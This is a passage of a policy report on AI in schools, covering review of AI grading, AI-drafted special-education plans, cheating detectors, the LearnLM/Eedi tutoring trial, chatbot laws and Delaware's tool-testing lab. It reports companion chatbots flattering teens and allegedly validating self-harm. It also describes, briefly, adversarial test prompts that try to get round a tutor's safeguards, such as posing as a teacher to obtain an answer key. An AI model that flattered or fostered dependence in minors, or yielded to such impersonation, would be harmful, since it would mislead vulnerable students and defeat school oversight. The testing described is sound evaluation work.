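Delaware's 2028 target for AI use counts only districts and charter schools that meet the state's "human-in-the-loop requirements", meaning that a person reviews what an AI produces before it takes effect. Marten's written testimony doesn't specify who must review the output or what they must check. A teacher who clicks "approve" without reading the output would still nominally be a human in the loop. The state's scan of AI tools also found that schools often used products in ways the vendors had not described, so a review designed for one use may not suit another.

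Teachers already use AI in grading, in preparing the legally required plans for students with disabilities, and in accusing students of cheating. In each case, a reviewer's ability to catch the AI's mistakes depends largely on what they can compare its output with.

### Grading open-ended work

To grade an essay, an AI system typically receives the student's text, the assignment and a rubric (a scoring guide), and returns a score, often with comments. On the Massachusetts state test, the MCAS, the rubric for grades 3 to 5 allows up to four points for developing ideas and three for standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A teacher can check a score by applying the rubric herself, but that takes about as long as grading the essay, so a teacher who wants to save time will check only some of the scores or skim the essays.

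In 2025, AI incorrectly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays. State officials blamed a temporary technical issue, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The article gives an average of one or two affected students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

Staff at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in July that some scores did not match the essays. The state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report discrepancies. A Lowell administrator rescored three essays and found one score off by one point and another off by two. She gave the third essay a six out of seven; it had originally received a zero, according to Briefly's summary of the story. A one-point error is harder to spot than a zero for a competent essay. The 1,400 cases came from a single malfunction, so they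 don't indicate how often AI misjudges essays when it is working normally.

In ordinary classrooms, teachers seem to find AI graders' comments more useful than their scores. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot of one grading platform in K-12 schools. Teachers did not treat its output as final, and they had to step in when the comments and the grade disagreed. Teachers can tell from such a mismatch that something is wrong, but they get no such signal if the AI misreads an essay and then writes comments that fit the wrong grade.

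A vendor's accuracy figure may be a poor guide to how well a system would grade a particular school's essays. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A school would therefore have to test a system on essays its own teachers had already graded, and test it again whenever the vendor changed the model.

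### Drafting plans for students with disabilities

An Individualized Education Program (IEP) is a legally binding plan for a student who qualifies for special education under the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA). It describes how the student is doing, sets measurable goals for the year and lists the support the school must provide. Parents, teachers and specialists normally write it together.

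The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published a report on AI and IEPs in October 2025. In its survey, 57% of special education teachers said they had used AI for an IEP or a Section 504 plan in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% the year before. (A Section 504 plan sets out accommodations under another disability law.) The share who had AI write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%, according to *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025). K-12 Dive reported that another 21% used it for only the narrative portion. The survey included 275 special education teachers, so sampling error alone could move the 57% by about six points either way. The percentages also don't show how carefully anyone read the drafts.

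AI appeals to teachers because writing goals for each student can take a long time. Michigan Public (2026) describes a California teacher who used to spend about 45 minutes on three or four goals for each student, partly because she had to search a thick binder for the right state standards. Edutopia profiles a teacher who gives ChatGPT a student's reading level, recent test data, and notes on interests and frustrations, but not the student's name. ChatGPT then organizes her notes, drafts goals, and suggests ways to measure progress.

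Specialized IEP generators can work from much less. Mian and Obinna (2025), in *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, tested public demonstrations of two of them for a technology law lab at Georgetown University. Each produced a plan almost immediately from a short description of a student. When information was missing, Playground IEP's tool made up details, in one case placing the student in fifth grade. MagicSchool's tool listed sensory problems for autistic students whose descriptions mentioned none. Both tools usually set the target for success at 80%, regardless of the student, and identical descriptions never produced the same plan twice.

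Mian and Obinna also gave MagicSchool's tool two descriptions of an autistic student that differed only in gender. Only the boy's plan listed strengths in technology and science. Their summary gives only examples, so it doesn't establish how common such differences are. But a teacher who reads only the girl's plan has no way to see the problem, because nothing in it is obviously wrong.

The teacher can compare every statement with the student's records and strike out anything nobody entered. The invented sensory problem is hard to catch because many autistic students do have one and the sentence looks reasonable. If the teacher misses it, the school is legally bound to carry out a plan based on it. CDT warned that a plan based on little information about the student and not significantly edited by a teacher would probably fail to meet IDEA's requirements.

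In some schools, human-written plans are a low standard for judging AI. Teachers have long picked goals from drop-down menus, and Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida told Blad that she can often tell which IEPs came from the same teacher by their repeated wording. Coleman and a colleague asked experienced special educators to rate goals written with and without ChatGPT, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The raters considered things like whether teachers in various classes could use a goal, which is a fair test of drafting, but a well-written goal can still be wrong for the student.

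A literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) found that AI may improve the goals that less experienced teachers write, while experienced teachers often do about as well without it. This makes it harder to rely on teachers to review AI drafts, because those who gain most from a draft are probably the least able to find its mistakes.

Under Georgia's guidance, educators should not use AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs. Parents may be less worried. In the CDT survey, 64% of parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan thought using AI to help develop it was a good idea. The senators asked GAO what oversight AI-assisted drafts of these plans receive.

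### Accusing a student of cheating

An AI detector usually receives only the finished text. It looks for patterns typical of AI writing and returns a label or a score, such as "98% AI-generated". *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that such a score could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. A teacher who confuses these meanings may accuse a student of something the score doesn't measure.

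The score also doesn't separate AI-assisted writing from text that AI wrote entirely. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), commercial detectors often flag both at high rates, even though a school may allow the first and punish the second. Yet in a 2024 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. The paper's own experiment tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, so it is weaker evidence about current products.

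The best-known false-positive figure is also old. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. Checking with a second detector would therefore have given students little protection. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged.

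Newer detectors can be far more accurate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only essays labeled "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. Even with an accurate detector, a school can wrongly flag many more students if it interprets the results this broadly.

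Suppose a high school collects 10,000 essays a year, of which students wrote 9,000 themselves and AI wrote 1,000. An AI detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 45 of the student-written essays (9,000 × 0.005). If it also catches 90% of the AI essays, it flags 900 of those, and about one accusation in 21 is false. Suppose the school then starts counting "mixed" labels and weaker results, and the false-positive rate rises to 5%. The detector now flags 450 student-written essays. Even if it catches all 1,000 AI essays, 31% of the accusations are false.

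The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays, the original detector would flag about 50 honest essays and 90 dishonest ones, so more than a third of the accused would be innocent. A vendor can still truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.5% in both schools.

The risk of a false flag grows with each essay a student submits. At the 0.5% rate, a student who writes ten honest essays a year has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing may trigger the detector repeatedly. A teacher could easily take the third flag as confirmation of the first two, when all three have the same innocent cause.

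Nothing in an essay's text proves who wrote it, so the teacher needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the work. When a North Carolina student was accused of AI cheating in May 2026, school guidance already stated that detectors were unreliable and should not be the sole factor, according to Legis1 (2026). Such guidance helps only if teachers collect other evidence. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home assignments with writing done in class or under supervision, so that teachers can compare the two.

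### Why reviewers approve too much

Jones told the senators that people who start using AI have "a tendency to trust everything that it spits out", News Radio KOTA reported. Experience doesn't necessarily end this habit. A teacher who has checked 200 good drafts has reason to expect the next one to be good, and will probably read it faster. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias".

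Writing a goal from scratch also requires a teacher to consult the student's file, while reviewing a draft does not. If she checks only whether a fluent draft sounds right, she will miss details that are plausible but made up.

AI saves work only if checking its output takes less time than doing the job. Jones's company would lose the time it saves on its courses if the experts who check the AI's drafts redid the research. Special education teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day, Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University told Blad, and many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs. A teacher with so little time may well approve a draft she would otherwise have questioned.

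Professional duty does not guarantee that people check AI's output either. In a Utah special education case, parents suing a school district relied on court decisions that AI had invented. NASET's legal update reports that the federal court ordered their attorney to pay the district $7,000.

Paying participants and giving them immediate feedback reduced cognitive surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but teachers rarely learn so quickly whether they were right. A teacher may not discover for months that an IEP goal was poor, and a falsely accused student may never be able to prove their innocence.

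Some proposals are meant to make the review harder to skip. Mian and Obinna suggest that IEP generators produce bulleted outlines instead of finished prose, so that a trained person has to think through and develop each point. Coleman and her colleague would have teachers tell parents which content came from AI and document their edits, which would show when nobody had changed anything. Mote asked Congress to let schools use federal training grants to pay teachers for the "hidden labor" of auditing AI outputs. These ideas address real causes of careless approval, but the outlines, at least, would reduce the time savings that make the generators attractive.

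### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on the British trial in which tutors supervised an AI by checking its messages. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British math-learning platform, ran the trial in five secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to get help from a tutor by online chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM, an AI model Google trained for teaching. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. All 17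 tutors were qualified teachers.

| Help the student received | Correct on retrying the same question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students retrying a question did clearly better with either kind of tutoring than with the hints. On the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor alone, but the 95% interval ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the advantage was real. They measured it on the same day, so they did not test whether it lasted.

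Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The more often quoted 76.4% also includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters. Most of those edits removed an emoji, but one fixed a mathematical error by changing a number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had understood and wanted to move on, and tutors noticed the students' frustration. These edits are good evidence that the tutors were paying attention and contributing something the AI lacked.

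The trial's safety results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. But the tutors who checked for errors afterward reviewed only the 926 drafts that someone had edited or rewritten, not the 2,691 that went out unchanged. A supervisor had already caught all five errors. This method could not find the errors that tutors missed, which matter most for judging supervision. To measure those, researchers would have to check the approved messages too, or plant known errors among the drafts and count how many got through.

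No student received LearnLM's messages without supervision, so the trial can't show how much the human tutors improved on the AI alone. A critic on the page of Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that supervised students in effect had two tutors. The objection doesn't undermine the results for the combination of AI and tutor, which the researchers set out to test, but it means those results can't be used as evidence for an unsupervised AI tutor.

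The tutors also had an easier review task than most teachers would. They checked short messages about multiple-choice math questions, with the correct answer supplied, while a teacher checking thirty essays or a full IEP has longer texts to read and no answer key. In a later role-play with 12 tutors, six of them acting as students, supervising LearnLM raised a tutor's estimated capacity from 35.4 to 41.2 sessions an hour, a gain of 16%. Careful review evidently takes up much of the time the AI saves.

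### Mote's 27% figure

Mote separately claimed in her written testimony that the Eedi platform analyzes students' errors, gives teachers the results, and increases "classroom efficacy by 27%". She gave no source for the number and did not define classroom efficacy. The footnote to her next sentence cites the LearnLM trial.

The closest match in that trial is a gain of 27.7 percentage points for supervised LearnLM over pre-written hints when students retried a question they had just missed. If her figure came from there, she misdescribed it, because the trial tested tutoring by chat, not diagnostic reports for classroom teachers. Human tutors working alone achieved a gain of 25.8 points. LearnLM added only about two points, and the interval for that difference included zero.

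A different study fits her description better. Eedi commissioned a randomized trial of its platform with 2,901 students aged 11 and 12 in 20 British schools, and reports two additional months of progress in math. The benefit took a year to appear, and another trial found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Eedi attributes the difference to implementation, saying that teachers in the successful trial used its analytics to plan their lessons. Although this is the company's own explanation of a disappointing result, it supports Mote's general point that the information has to reach a teacher who acts on it, but not the 27% figure.

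Better evidence may come soon. Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second AI tutor trial in April 2026, and J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi planned for the 2026–27 school year, with about 5,900 students and standardized math tests.

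## Stricter rules for consumer chatbots than for classroom tools

Mote's "waterfall" would place heavy safety and privacy controls on open-ended consumer chatbots and companion chatbots, and lighter ones on tools with a narrow teaching purpose. The AI tutor in the British trial, which handled only math questions and had a qualified teacher checking its messages, would face lighter rules than a chatbot that will discuss anything with a student alone at home, where nobody checks its messages. Mote wanted federal policy to be "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". She named tools that belong at the top and bottom of the waterfall, but did not define the levels in between or list the controls for each level.

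Public chatbots such as ChatGPT would face the strictest rules, because they have no fixed subject and their developers gain when people keep coming back. So would companion apps. Text-to-speech readers would face the lightest rules. They read aloud text that someone else wrote, so the main risk is what happens to the student's data.

Math tutors are harder to classify because some converse more freely than others. Mote praised Alabama programs that adjust the difficulty of word problems to a student's performance, and a program that does only this should face some of the lightest rules. A tutor that chats freely about the student's work should face stricter ones. If it will also discuss personal matters, such as a breakup, there is little reason to regulate it less strictly than ChatGPT.

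### Who would pay for uniform rules

Mote faulted chatbot companies for trying to please and retain users, but school vendors have some of the same incentives. She said districts routinely buy software based on marketing promises or general popularity, so a vendor also benefits from making products students like.

She argued for lighter rules on classroom tools to protect students' access to them. She listed speech synthesis for students with speech impairments, annotated text for students with dyslexia, and specialized chatbots for autistic students. In New Jersey, she said, schools use AI to translate science and social studies texts for students still learning English. She feared that rural and poor districts would lose such tools if one law imposed the same compliance costs on all AI products.

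Students in those districts also have fewer alternatives. Mote cited an August 2020 analysis showing that about one in three Black and Latino households, and more than 36% of rural ones, lacked high-speed internet or a dedicated computer. Today's shares may be quite different, but a student with no computer at home loses more when a school drops a tool.

The argument is stronger against rules that schools must follow, such as a duty to audit every product, than against rules for developers. A district doesn't need a legal team to comply with a law that applies to OpenAI, though such a law could still hurt the district if vendors raised prices or withdrew products.

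One of Mote's examples, a chatbot that helps an autistic student practice conversation, could fit at either end of the waterfall. Its purpose is assistive, which puts it at the bottom, but it may work by playing a friend, which would put it at the top.

### Screen value and screen time

Mote made a related argument that limits on screen time are a blunt measure. She would instead judge "screen value", meaning whether the student is actively engaged, whether the activity serves a teaching purpose, and whether the tool is safe by design. A time limit treats 30 minutes of watching videos the same as 30 minutes of revising an essay with a screen reader. She said strict limits especially harm the one in five children with learning disabilities or attention issues, because the limits can take away text-to-speech and other tools that schools must provide.

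Her best example is reading. She would have schools buy printed books to build comprehension, except for students who need digital text because of a disability. Young children practicing decoding, or turning letters into sounds, need a lot of repetition, which she thinks software supplies well. The Duval County tutoring study fits her point, since older children received as much tutoring as the second-graders but did not benefit.

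She overstated paper's advantage, though. She said screen reading is "six to eight times less effective" for comprehension, citing a 2018 meta-analysis by Delgado and colleagues that found a difference of only about 0.2 standard deviations in paper's favor.

A bigger problem is that nobody can yet measure screen value. Mote herself asked Congress to fund the research needed to define it. Parents and principals can count minutes now, and a time limit with an exemption for disability accommodations would meet her most serious objection. Minutes may also matter in their own right for companion chatbots, because one worry is that these chatbots take up time a teenager would otherwise spend with people.

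### What "purpose-built" tells a school

The waterfall depends on distinguishing classroom tools from consumer products. But Mote told the senators that the "vast majority" of software sold to schools is consumer technology with an educational layer on top. A vendor can make such a product by paying for access to a general AI model, adding hidden instructions about how to respond, and building filters and a teacher dashboard around it.

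That layer can make a difference. GPT Tutor, which avoided most of the harm in the Turkish trial, ran on the same model as the plain chatbot, but its layer included guidance from teachers about the problems. Another vendor might add just a few lines telling the model to be encouraging, and could also call its product purpose-built. If Mote is right about the market, a light tier of rules open to anything sold as education software would mostly admit products she considers inadequate.

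Someone would therefore have to check each tool's tier. Vendors could classify their own tools, but they would have a reason to choose the tier with the lightest rules. Mote wants a restored federal technology office to evaluate classroom tools with the Commerce Department's standards experts, though she didn't say it would assign the tiers. Any central reviewer would have thousands of tools to check. Mote cited a 2025 report that districts used an average of 2,982 different digital tools over a school year.

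The reviewer would also need evidence from test conversations with the tool, including conversations its designers did not plan for, such as a 13-year-old telling a math chatbot that she hates herself. A contract shows what the vendor has promised about data, and a product description shows what the tool is for, but neither shows how the tool responds to a message like that.

State legislators have already run into this problem with chatbots outside schools. Many bills exclude customer service chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that these chatbots may also answer general questions, and that many proposals don't settle which rules then apply. Exemptions also attract lobbying. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar state bills, most of which exclude "web applications", a term that might let Google and Meta avoid the rules. *Google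 is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Lighter rules for education would give them another exemption to seek.

A correct classification can become outdated if a vendor switches to a different AI model, lets the tool remember past conversations, or adds a voice. The vendor can do any of these without changing the product's name or contract. A text-to-speech reader that gains a button for asking questions about the page is now partly a chatbot. Such additions are likely to become routine, since one interviewee told Education Week (2025) that AI "is going to be built into all tools now". A workable waterfall would need vendors to report major changes and a reviewer to test the tool again. Small vendors might struggle with this, because the company that supplies their model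 may update it on its own schedule.

The day after the hearing, Whiteboard Advisors concluded that policymakers must draw the line between consumer chatbots and classroom tools before the evidence shows where it belongs. The trials support this, since some students learned more with an ordinary chatbot and others gained nothing from a specially designed tutor.

### The case for strict rules on classroom tools

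Murphy's proposal for experts to approve the products that schools give to teachers would reverse the waterfall's priorities, because Mote would lighten the rules for most of those products. At the end of the exchange, according to his office's transcript, Murphy imagined a classroom product that steers teachers toward the company's other products, whether or not these help students. A company that has a contract with a school still has a reason to do this.

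There are other reasons to be strict about classroom tools. Students can't easily refuse software that a teacher assigns, whereas they can delete a companion app, and parents may reasonably assume that the school has checked it. Classroom tools may also hold grades and disability records, so a privacy failure could do more harm. Software made for schools can also make serious mistakes. The generators that invented details for students' special education plans were specialized products, not consumer chatbots.

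Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting a New York bill, warns that students who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to take a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted source. If so, an educational setting could make a chatbot more persuasive on subjects it was never meant to cover.

Mote would still apply privacy standards to low-risk tools, and she also wants schools to refuse products that lack a minimum of evidence. She and Murphy largely agree that someone should check classroom software, but they disagree about whether the government should have to approve it first. Prior approval would keep out more bad products, but it would take time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than the maker of a dyslexia tool. A reasonable compromise would require approval only for tools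 that hold open-ended conversations with students, whatever their makers call them.

### How students become attached

Companion chatbots are the clearest case for strict rules. A companion is available at any hour and never gets bored or needs anything in return. It approves of what the user tells it, which makes it easier to confide in again. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can mention them later, as a friend would, which gives the user more reason to return. A teenager who finds this easier than dealing with classmates may spend less time with them. The teenager then gets less practice at handling disagreement, which makes classmates seem even harder to deal with.

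Mote argued that adolescents are especially vulnerable because their prefrontal cortex, which is involved in judgment and self-control, is still developing. They may mistake a chatbot's expressions of sympathy for real feeling. She called the difference between the two the "empathy gap".

The account is plausible, but the evidence she cited cannot show how often it happens. One of her sources, by Namvarpour and colleagues, analyzed Reddit posts in which teenagers described relying too much on companion chatbots. Such posts can show how a dependence develops, but people without a problem have little reason to write them. A lonely teenager may also turn to a companion chatbot because friendships have already failed. Long trials with teenagers would help separate cause from effect, but the companion trial in the Stanford review lasted two weeks and involved university students.

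Mote also cited the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. She stated as fact that AI had validated thoughts of self-harm, discouraged users from seeking human help and directly contributed to such crises, but in the Raine case these are allegations in his family's lawsuit against OpenAI. The case involves ChatGPT, a general chatbot, which is one reason to doubt that rules covering only companion apps would be enough.

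### What the surveys measured

Mote's figures on attachment come from a July 2025 survey by Linewize, which sells software that schools use to monitor students. Staff at 60% of American schools reported students confiding in chatbots instead of teachers or parents, and staff at 45% reported students becoming emotionally attached to AI companions.

These are percentages of schools, not students, and a single student may be enough for a school to answer yes. If every school had 500 students and one student in 500 confided in a chatbot, about 63% of schools would have at least one such student (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), slightly more than Linewize found. The real share of students could be far higher, because staff don't see most of what students do on their phones. But the senators can't tell from the survey whether the problem affects a few students in each school or a third of them. Linewize also benefits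 when schools worry about what students do online.

Surveys of teenagers are more informative. Common Sense Media reports that in 2025 nearly three quarters of American teens had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. One in three found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends, and one in three had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. Common Sense Media isn't neutral either, since it campaigns for stricter laws. Its figures show that companion use is common, but not that most users are dependent, since a teenager can enjoy these conversations and still have plenty of friends.

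### Bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would restrict chatbots for minors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in 2025. That version would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors. A Senate committee unanimously approved the bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Hawley champions GUARD Act...* (Koch, 2026).

A week after the education hearing, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set national rules on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill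 to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

The House passed a children's online safety package in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure was an obstacle. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, some covering chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Lawmakers still had not agreed on October 9, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described hopes for a compromise after the midterm elections.

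### State laws

States have gone much further, with the first laws focused on disclosure and emergencies. New York's 2025 law requires AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are not talking to a person, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). California followed that October with similar rules, plus break reminders for minors and a ban on showing them sexually explicit material, as summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

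MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws that year. The Trump administration has generally warned states against regulating AI, but MultiState notes that the administration asked Congress not to override state laws protecting children from harmful chatbots.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stronger law on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported the law, which legislators named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to write safety plans and build in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents. An alert could save a life, but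 a student who fears a parent's reaction may stop confiding in the chatbot without turning to anyone else.

New York's second law is stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to users under 18. With these users, a chatbot must not present itself as human, claim a personal relationship, flatter them, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or encourage secrecy. It also must not use health information or personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

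Several of these features, especially the limit on memory, correspond directly to the steps by which attachment forms. But read literally, that limit would also prevent a chatbot from considering a suicidal remark that a student made the day before.

A company must check that a user is an adult before offering the banned features, and the user's own claim to be over 18 isn't enough. The company must offer more than one way to check, including one that preserves anonymity or doesn't require government identification. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, reads this as shifting the burden to companies, since most earlier laws apply only if a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticizes age verification as an ineffective idea borrowed from social media rules and prefers parental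 controls and targeted safeguards. A company could avoid the checks in New York by removing the banned features for everyone.

The law looks at what a chatbot does and largely ignores what its maker calls it. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it treats the four examples differently from Mote's waterfall:

| Tool | Mote's waterfall | New York's law from 2027 |
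|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Heavy controls | Covered; must avoid the twelve features with minors |
| Companion app | Heavy controls | Covered; minors lose most of what makes it a companion |
| Math tutor | Lighter controls | Covered if it converses, unless a narrow exception applies |
| Text-to-speech reader | Lightest controls | Not covered if it only reads text aloud |

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill had no exemption for education, and warned that companies might withdraw tools that poorer students rely on in place of private tutors. The final law has no education exemption either. It does exempt chatbots that are offered solely for "research or technical assistance" and cannot respond on other topics, so a math tutor that discusses only math might qualify.

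A tutor outside that exception would still be legal if it avoided the twelve features, so the Business Council's warning seems exaggerated. But some of the features resemble ordinary teaching. A tutor might break the law by taking on the role of an authority figure, praising a student too warmly, or asking unprompted whether the student is frustrated. In the British trial, the human tutors noticed students' frustration and the AI missed it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), said that several categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear where normal conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify them, and it would be useful to start by defining flattery in a way that permits praise such as "good work."

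## Testing AI tools before schools use them

New York's law lets the attorney general seek penalties after a chatbot has interacted inappropriately with a child. Delaware set up its AI Assurance Lab to find such problems before a district relies on the product. Governor Matt Meyer announced the plan for the lab on January 10, 2026, at a summit for educators and AI vendors, and said it would be the first of its kind in the country, according to the Cape Gazette's *Meyer unveils plan to help schools tap artificial intelligence* (2026).

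### How Delaware's lab works

The state began with its scan of the AI tools schools already used. About 70% of the reported uses were by adults, so a lab that tested only student chatbots would have missed most of them. According to Marten, the scan also showed that some school systems could not tell whether or how a tool processed student data.

Reviewers first read the vendor's documents on privacy, security, accessibility, equity, the design of the AI system and its intended use. They then use the product, entering planned prompts and scoring the replies against a common rubric. The reviewers are educators, administrators and staff from the state's education and technology departments, and the lab trains them to do this testing.

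Some prompts describe ordinary classroom situations, some leave out information the tool needs, and some are adversarial attempts to get around the tool's safeguards. For a program that drafts special education plans, a reviewer might describe a student without giving a grade level. A good tool would ask for it. Playground IEP's generator would do badly on that test, because it placed a student in fifth grade without being told to. To test a math tutor's safeguards, a reviewer might pose as a teacher who urgently needs the answer key.

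Reviewers document every output and must support every score with written evidence. If a reviewer marks a tool down for accuracy, anyone who disagrees can check the reply that led to the score. The vendor can then respond, clarify or send more evidence before the state finalizes and publishes its findings. This protects vendors from careless reviews, but a vendor could also fix only the failure it was shown and leave similar ones in place. The lab would need to test the tool with new prompts to find out whether that had happened.

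The rubric follows the four priorities in Delaware's guidance and borrows from several outside frameworks, including a risk management guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology; HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models on many measures; and AILuminate, which tests how models respond to hazardous requests. Neither HELM nor AILuminate was designed to measure whether students learn.

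The lab is carefully designed, but there is little public evidence yet of how much of this it has done or how well it works. In April 2026, Marten's department said Delaware was still developing the lab, according to GACEC's *General Membership April Meeting Minutes 2026* (2026), the record of a state advisory council on people with disabilities. In June, Marten told the Senate that the state had launched it. In her testimony, she did not name any product the lab had reviewed or give its budget, staff size or number of completed reviews. These details, and the rubric itself, were still hard to find online in early December 2026.

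Schools may also have started using an AI product at least two months before the lab was ready, if a Delaware resident's account is right. Michelle Parsons wrote in a Cape Gazette letter, *AI must be governed wisely* (2026), that the state had already signed a statewide AI contract and that schools could start using the product in February.

### What a review can miss

An AI tool can respond well to a request once and badly the next time. Suppose a tutor responds dangerously to 1% of messages from students in distress. A reviewer who tries 50 such messages has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures (0.99⁵⁰), and would need about 300 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. If students across a state sent 10,000 such messages, about 100 would get a dangerous reply. Adversarial prompts are more likely to expose failures because they target likely weak points, but a review that finds no failures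 still can't show that rare ones never happen.

A review can also go out of date, as can a tool's place in Mote's waterfall. The Delaware Department of Education's *Implementing AI for Districts and Charter Schools* notes that many school tools run on ChatGPT or Gemini and change quickly. EdReports (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates teaching materials, describes vendors adding AI features to programs that schools already use. A lab that reviewed only new purchases would miss these additions.

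The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends that states write model contract clauses on audit rights and termination. With these clauses, a district could have a tool checked again after an update and end the contract if the tool failed. Without them, the district might have to keep paying for the failed tool for the rest of the contract.

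Testing a chatbot's replies also can't show whether its maker will stay in business. Education Week reported that Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy, and that prosecutors charged the company's founder with fraud. A district needs to look at a company's finances as well as its software.

The most important gap is that reviewers can't see how much students learn. They can see that a tutor gives hints and withholds answers, but not what a student remembers a month later. In the American trial by Cao and colleagues, a reviewer would probably have preferred the version that offered encouragement and hints, but the students who got it scored lower on the test afterwards.

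Marten proposed having teachers try the tools with their own students. "They will tell you if learning is enhanced," she said, according to Vilcarino. Teachers can tell whether a tool confuses a class or fits the lesson, but it is harder to judge by watching whether it improves learning, especially without a similar class that didn't use it. In the Turkish trial, students' practice scores with GPT Tutor would have misled a watching teacher about whether the tool improved learning.

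Parsons made a similar complaint in her letter, writing that guardrails "manage risk, not results." Delaware does include instructional quality among its concerns. Georgia's guidance directs schools to a catalog of approved apps that reviewers vetted only for privacy and security, according to The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026). The education nonprofit Bellwether (July 2026) counted several frameworks for checking the safety of AI tools, including one from Mote's alliance, but only two purchasing frameworks that address quality, both at an early stage.

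### The four ESSA evidence tiers

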